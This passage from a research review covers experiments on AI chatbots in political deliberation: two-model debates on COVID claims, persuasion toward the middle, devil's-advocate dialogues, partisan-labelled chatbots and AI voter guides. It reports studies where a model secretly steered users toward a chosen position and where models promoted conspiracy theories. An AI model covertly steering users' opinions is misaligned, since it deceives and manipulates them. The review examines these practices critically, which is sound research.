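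A structured disagreement could help with sycophancy and the lack of shared information, because it would give supporters and opponents the same positions and objections. It could not replace meeting people. DeliberationBench doesn't show whether a structured disagreement would be enough, because the researchers tested no model that set out the positions in a fixed way. They also had not preregistered the comparison between the parties.

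Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to reproduce the polls' results, because a model might move opinion in the opposite direction from a poll for a good reason, such as telling people something the briefing left out. Poll organizers also have to choose what goes into the briefing, and no process for choosing is free of bias.

### Two models debate a factual claim

On a question of fact, researchers can measure whether a conversation makes people more accurate. Talking with a model that argues for only one side may not make them more accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions, and arguing for the truth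 had no consistent advantage. People rated the models that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative than those that debunked one. A later correction could reverse the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory, which suggests that people also need to hear from someone who will dispute the model's claims.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement in which a second model does this. The researchers recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

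Each session had three steps:

1. The judge said whether a claim was true or false, and how confident they were.
2. The judge either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds, or heard from a single copy that argued for one side. In both cases the models could cite sources and the judge could ask questions.
3. The judge answered again.

The single adviser argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after each kind of session.

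| Judges | Debate | Single adviser | Debate's lead afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points (not reliable) |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over the single adviser was larger among mainstream judges mainly because the adviser made them less accurate. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6 percent of sessions with a debate.

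The likely reason is that an opponent can point out the weaknesses in a false claim. Someone who hears only a well-argued case for the claim has to find them alone. Objections in a structured disagreement also point out weaknesses, and in Wang and colleagues' study of AI explanations, argument maps helped people catch a model's mistakes on verbal puzzles.

Hearing two sides seems to be more informative when they respond to each other. This may explain why the result here differs from those of the experiments on false balance, in which hearing both sides gave people a worse picture of the evidence. Koehler's participants read two short comments that didn't answer each other, whereas Rahman and colleagues' debaters rebutted each other's claims and took questions. Schmid and colleagues also found that rebutting a vaccine opponent's claims worked better than outnumbering the opponent.

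Judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, though still not very realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person was right and 0 if they were wrong. A perfect score is 0, and always being 50 percent sure gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser.

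### How reliable an adviser has to be

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak opponent for debate, because a good chatbot would do much better on many factual questions. Rahman and colleagues report judges' accuracy separately for sessions in which the adviser was right and sessions in which it was wrong, which makes a fairer comparison possible. Combining their figures, judges gave the correct answer in about 84 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for it and in about 37 percent when the adviser argued against it. If an adviser is right in a share *p* of cases, judges' expected accuracy is:

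Accuracy = 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*)

When *p* is about 0.7, this equals the 70 percent accuracy that judges achieved after debates. If the adviser were right 60 percent of the time, judges would be right about 65 percent of the time, so they would do better with a debate. If the adviser were right 90 percent of the time, judges would be right about 79 percent of the time, so they would do better with the adviser.

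The calculation is rough, because judges might trust an adviser more if they knew it had a good record, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot than a falsehood it was told to defend. Still, it shows why the experiment supports laying out both sides on only some factual questions. Debate helps most when a question has an answer but no source gives it reliably. When a source is nearly always right, making people judge a debate will lead some of them to the wrong answer.

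We can't learn much about questions of value from this experiment. If two models debated whether one lost job outweighs raises for a dozen other workers, nobody could score the judges' answers. The debate might help people understand the choice better, but testing that would require a different measure.

### A chatbot that argues for the middle

Some researchers have tried to reduce polarization by having a model persuade people to moderate their views. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). He left out people who chose the midpoint (keep support at its current level). The rest talked with GPT-4o for six minutes. For half of them, the model had secret instructions to move them to the midpoint and arguments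 to use.

Walter reports that this reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points. Participants ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group, and the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 percent, from 1.86 points to 1.58. A month later, the effect was still significant among the 70 percent who answered a follow-up survey. Most people had not changed their answer, so the average reflects larger changes by a minority.

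Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their views. This could have increased polarization and made the persuasive chatbot look better by comparison. It probably wasn't a serious problem, because the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found that conversations with AI could reduce people's confidence in their beliefs, but found no evidence that they increased it.

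People who talked with the persuasive chatbot said they understood their opponents better, but they did not feel warmer toward them or see their opponents' moral values as more similar to their own. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's opinions but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they treated political opponents.

A larger objection is that the chatbot argued for keeping support for Ukraine at its current level without telling people that this was its aim, and someone could have good reasons to reject that policy. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the midpoint between two positions is also a position. On a question of fact, the same technique could reduce polarization by moving people who were right halfway toward people who were wrong. A structured disagreement lets readers decide whether to change their views, so it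 might reduce polarization less, but any convergence would be easier to defend.

Walter's other experiment suggests that a list of arguments might reduce polarization as much as a persuasive chatbot does. He asked people whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, then assigned about 280 people to each of three treatments. Some talked with a chatbot that could tailor its arguments to each person, and some talked with a person from the other side who would earn $1 for changing their answer. The rest read little more than a pro-con list, with one set of arguments for each side. All three groups moved toward the midpoint by roughly 10 percentage points, and no treatment was reliably better than another. Argyle and colleagues also found that neither tailored messages nor interaction persuaded people much more than a single generic message.

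However, this experiment had no untreated control group. Walter had again excluded people at the midpoint, and people with stronger views tend to give milder answers when asked again. Some of the 10-point change may come from that tendency rather than from anything they read or heard.

### Arguing one's own side or the other side

Teachers often have students argue for a position they disagree with, hoping to make them more open-minded. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works when the opponent is a chatbot. Most of the 527 American participants argued with GPT-5.1 about a subject such as voting by mail. Some defended their own view and others the opposite view, while the model argued against them. A small comparison group wrote essays instead.

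Contrary to the researchers' prediction, arguing for one's own view reduced polarization more than playing devil's advocate. It had a larger immediate effect on people's opinions (d = 0.20) and on the difference between how they saw their own side and the other side (d = 0.21). People who defended their own view heard the model argue capably against it, while those who played devil's advocate heard the model defend what they already believed. Hearing the other side's case seems to have mattered more than having to make it, which fits Mill's advice to listen to people who argue for it in earnest.

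The benefit may not have lasted. Two weeks later, participants' views of the two sides differed as much as they had at the start. But the researchers were now asking about people who disagreed on a new subject, so this doesn't show that feelings about the original opponents had also reverted.

By contrast, the people who had argued for the opposite view showed no increase during the first session in their general tendency to take other people's perspectives, but it was slightly higher two weeks later. The researchers suggest that people kept thinking about arguments they had come up with themselves. They had not planned this analysis, and only ten essay writers remained for comparison, so the idea needs testing in a larger study.

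### When a chatbot defies expectations

Polarization can also fall without people changing their own opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. It either agreed or disagreed with them, regardless of which party it claimed. A Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk with a "Republican" who also opposed them.

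The table compares the two unexpected combinations with a chatbot that was from the person's own party and agreed with them. The outcomes are affective polarization and how far apart people thought the parties were on the issue. Before the conversations, these averaged 47.5 and 49.5 points, respectively.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Perceived distance between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 |
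| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 |

An opponent who agreed mainly made people feel warmer toward the other party, while a fellow partisan who disagreed mainly made them feel cooler toward their own. Cooling toward one's own party counts statistically as depolarization, but it is a less attractive way to achieve it. People were also less satisfied with these unexpected conversations, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least a month later.

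Chatbots don't belong to parties, so a company could not honestly use this technique. But an answer could truthfully mention that some Republicans support a higher minimum wage and some Democrats worry about its cost. An answer that labels one position "Democratic" and the other "Republican" might confirm people's expectations and lose the benefit. Kim and colleagues did not test written answers, but their results are a reason to organize positions by their supporting arguments instead of by party.

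### Balanced and opinionated assistants compared

The central comparison for structured disagreement is between an assistant that lays out positions and one that argues for a side or gives a verdict, and it remains largely untested. Aldahoul and colleagues tested both a balanced model and models that argued for a side, but they measured only opinions. Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy, but only on questions of fact, and their single adviser defended a side it had not chosen.

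Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, made a direct comparison with 83 students. The question was whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student talked with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5:

- A balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's view and one against it. Afterward, 31 percent of students had changed their position.
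- An opposing chatbot disagreed with everything the student said. It changed 59 percent of positions.
- A reinforcing chatbot agreed with everything. It changed 33 percent.

These figures count anyone who moved between agreeing, disagreeing and having no clear position. Oddly, a third of the students changed position after talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, which suggests that many of the changes had little to do with the arguments. The only reliable difference was between the opposing and balanced chatbots. Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, though they often described its reasoning as stronger.

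Song and colleagues interpret the larger shift as a sign that students were more open to revising their opinions. It could equally mean that students gave in to a chatbot that kept disagreeing with them. The study didn't test what students knew or how well they could explain each side, and either test would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### AI voter guides

Voter guides are well suited to testing balanced assistants because they have to serve people of every party. According to Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, surveys find that 10 to 15 percent of Americans already use chatbots to learn about elections.

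Early results are encouraging. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used the guide rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported warmer feelings toward the other party's supporters. In three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues, nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who belonged to no party talked with a chatbot about where the parties stood on issues they cared about. Macdonald (2026) reports large effects on knowledge. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a similar chatbot said they had learned something. People who already liked AI reported learning more, which is a reason to prefer tests of knowledge to self-reports.

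None of these studies shows that balance was responsible, because a voter could also learn a lot from a guide that recommended a candidate and explained why. For example, *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports a 2024 experiment in which California voters used either a chatbot or the state's ordinary digital guide to answer questions about ballot measures. The chatbot drew on the same official guide, so the experiment compares two ways of delivering information rather than a balanced account with an opinionated one.

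A study now under way comes closer to testing cruxes. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for discussing ballot measures. Its "reflective mode" asks users which values are behind their reaction, what their position depends on, and what would change their view. The last two questions resemble those in the double crux procedure, but no opponent answers them too. According to the team's own account, *CivicChats*, the study will compare the chatbot's three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. It will test how well voters understand a ballot measure and its tradeoffs, how confident they are, and how well they can justify their positions. The planned outcomes don't include polarization, and none of the comparisons the team describes involves a chatbot that recommends how to vote.

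### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign each person one of four answers to the same question: a verdict with reasons, a verdict followed by the best objections, a paragraph for each side, or the main positions with their cruxes. All four should draw on the same facts, so that no group learns more simply because its answer contains more. The questions should cover settled facts, unresolved factual disputes and values, since the best format may differ among them.

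The researchers would measure people's opinions and their feelings about opponents before and after they talk with the model. They would also give a short quiz on the facts and ask people to explain the other side's view in words its supporters would accept. Another survey a month later would be essential because most of the effects Kim and colleagues found disappeared quickly.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

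n = 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size Zhu and colleagues found, would require 400 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would require 1,600. Song and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each group, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or larger. A trial of four formats would need 6,400 people to detect an effect of 0.1, which is fewer than Stray and colleagues recruited to rate the answers in PARETO.
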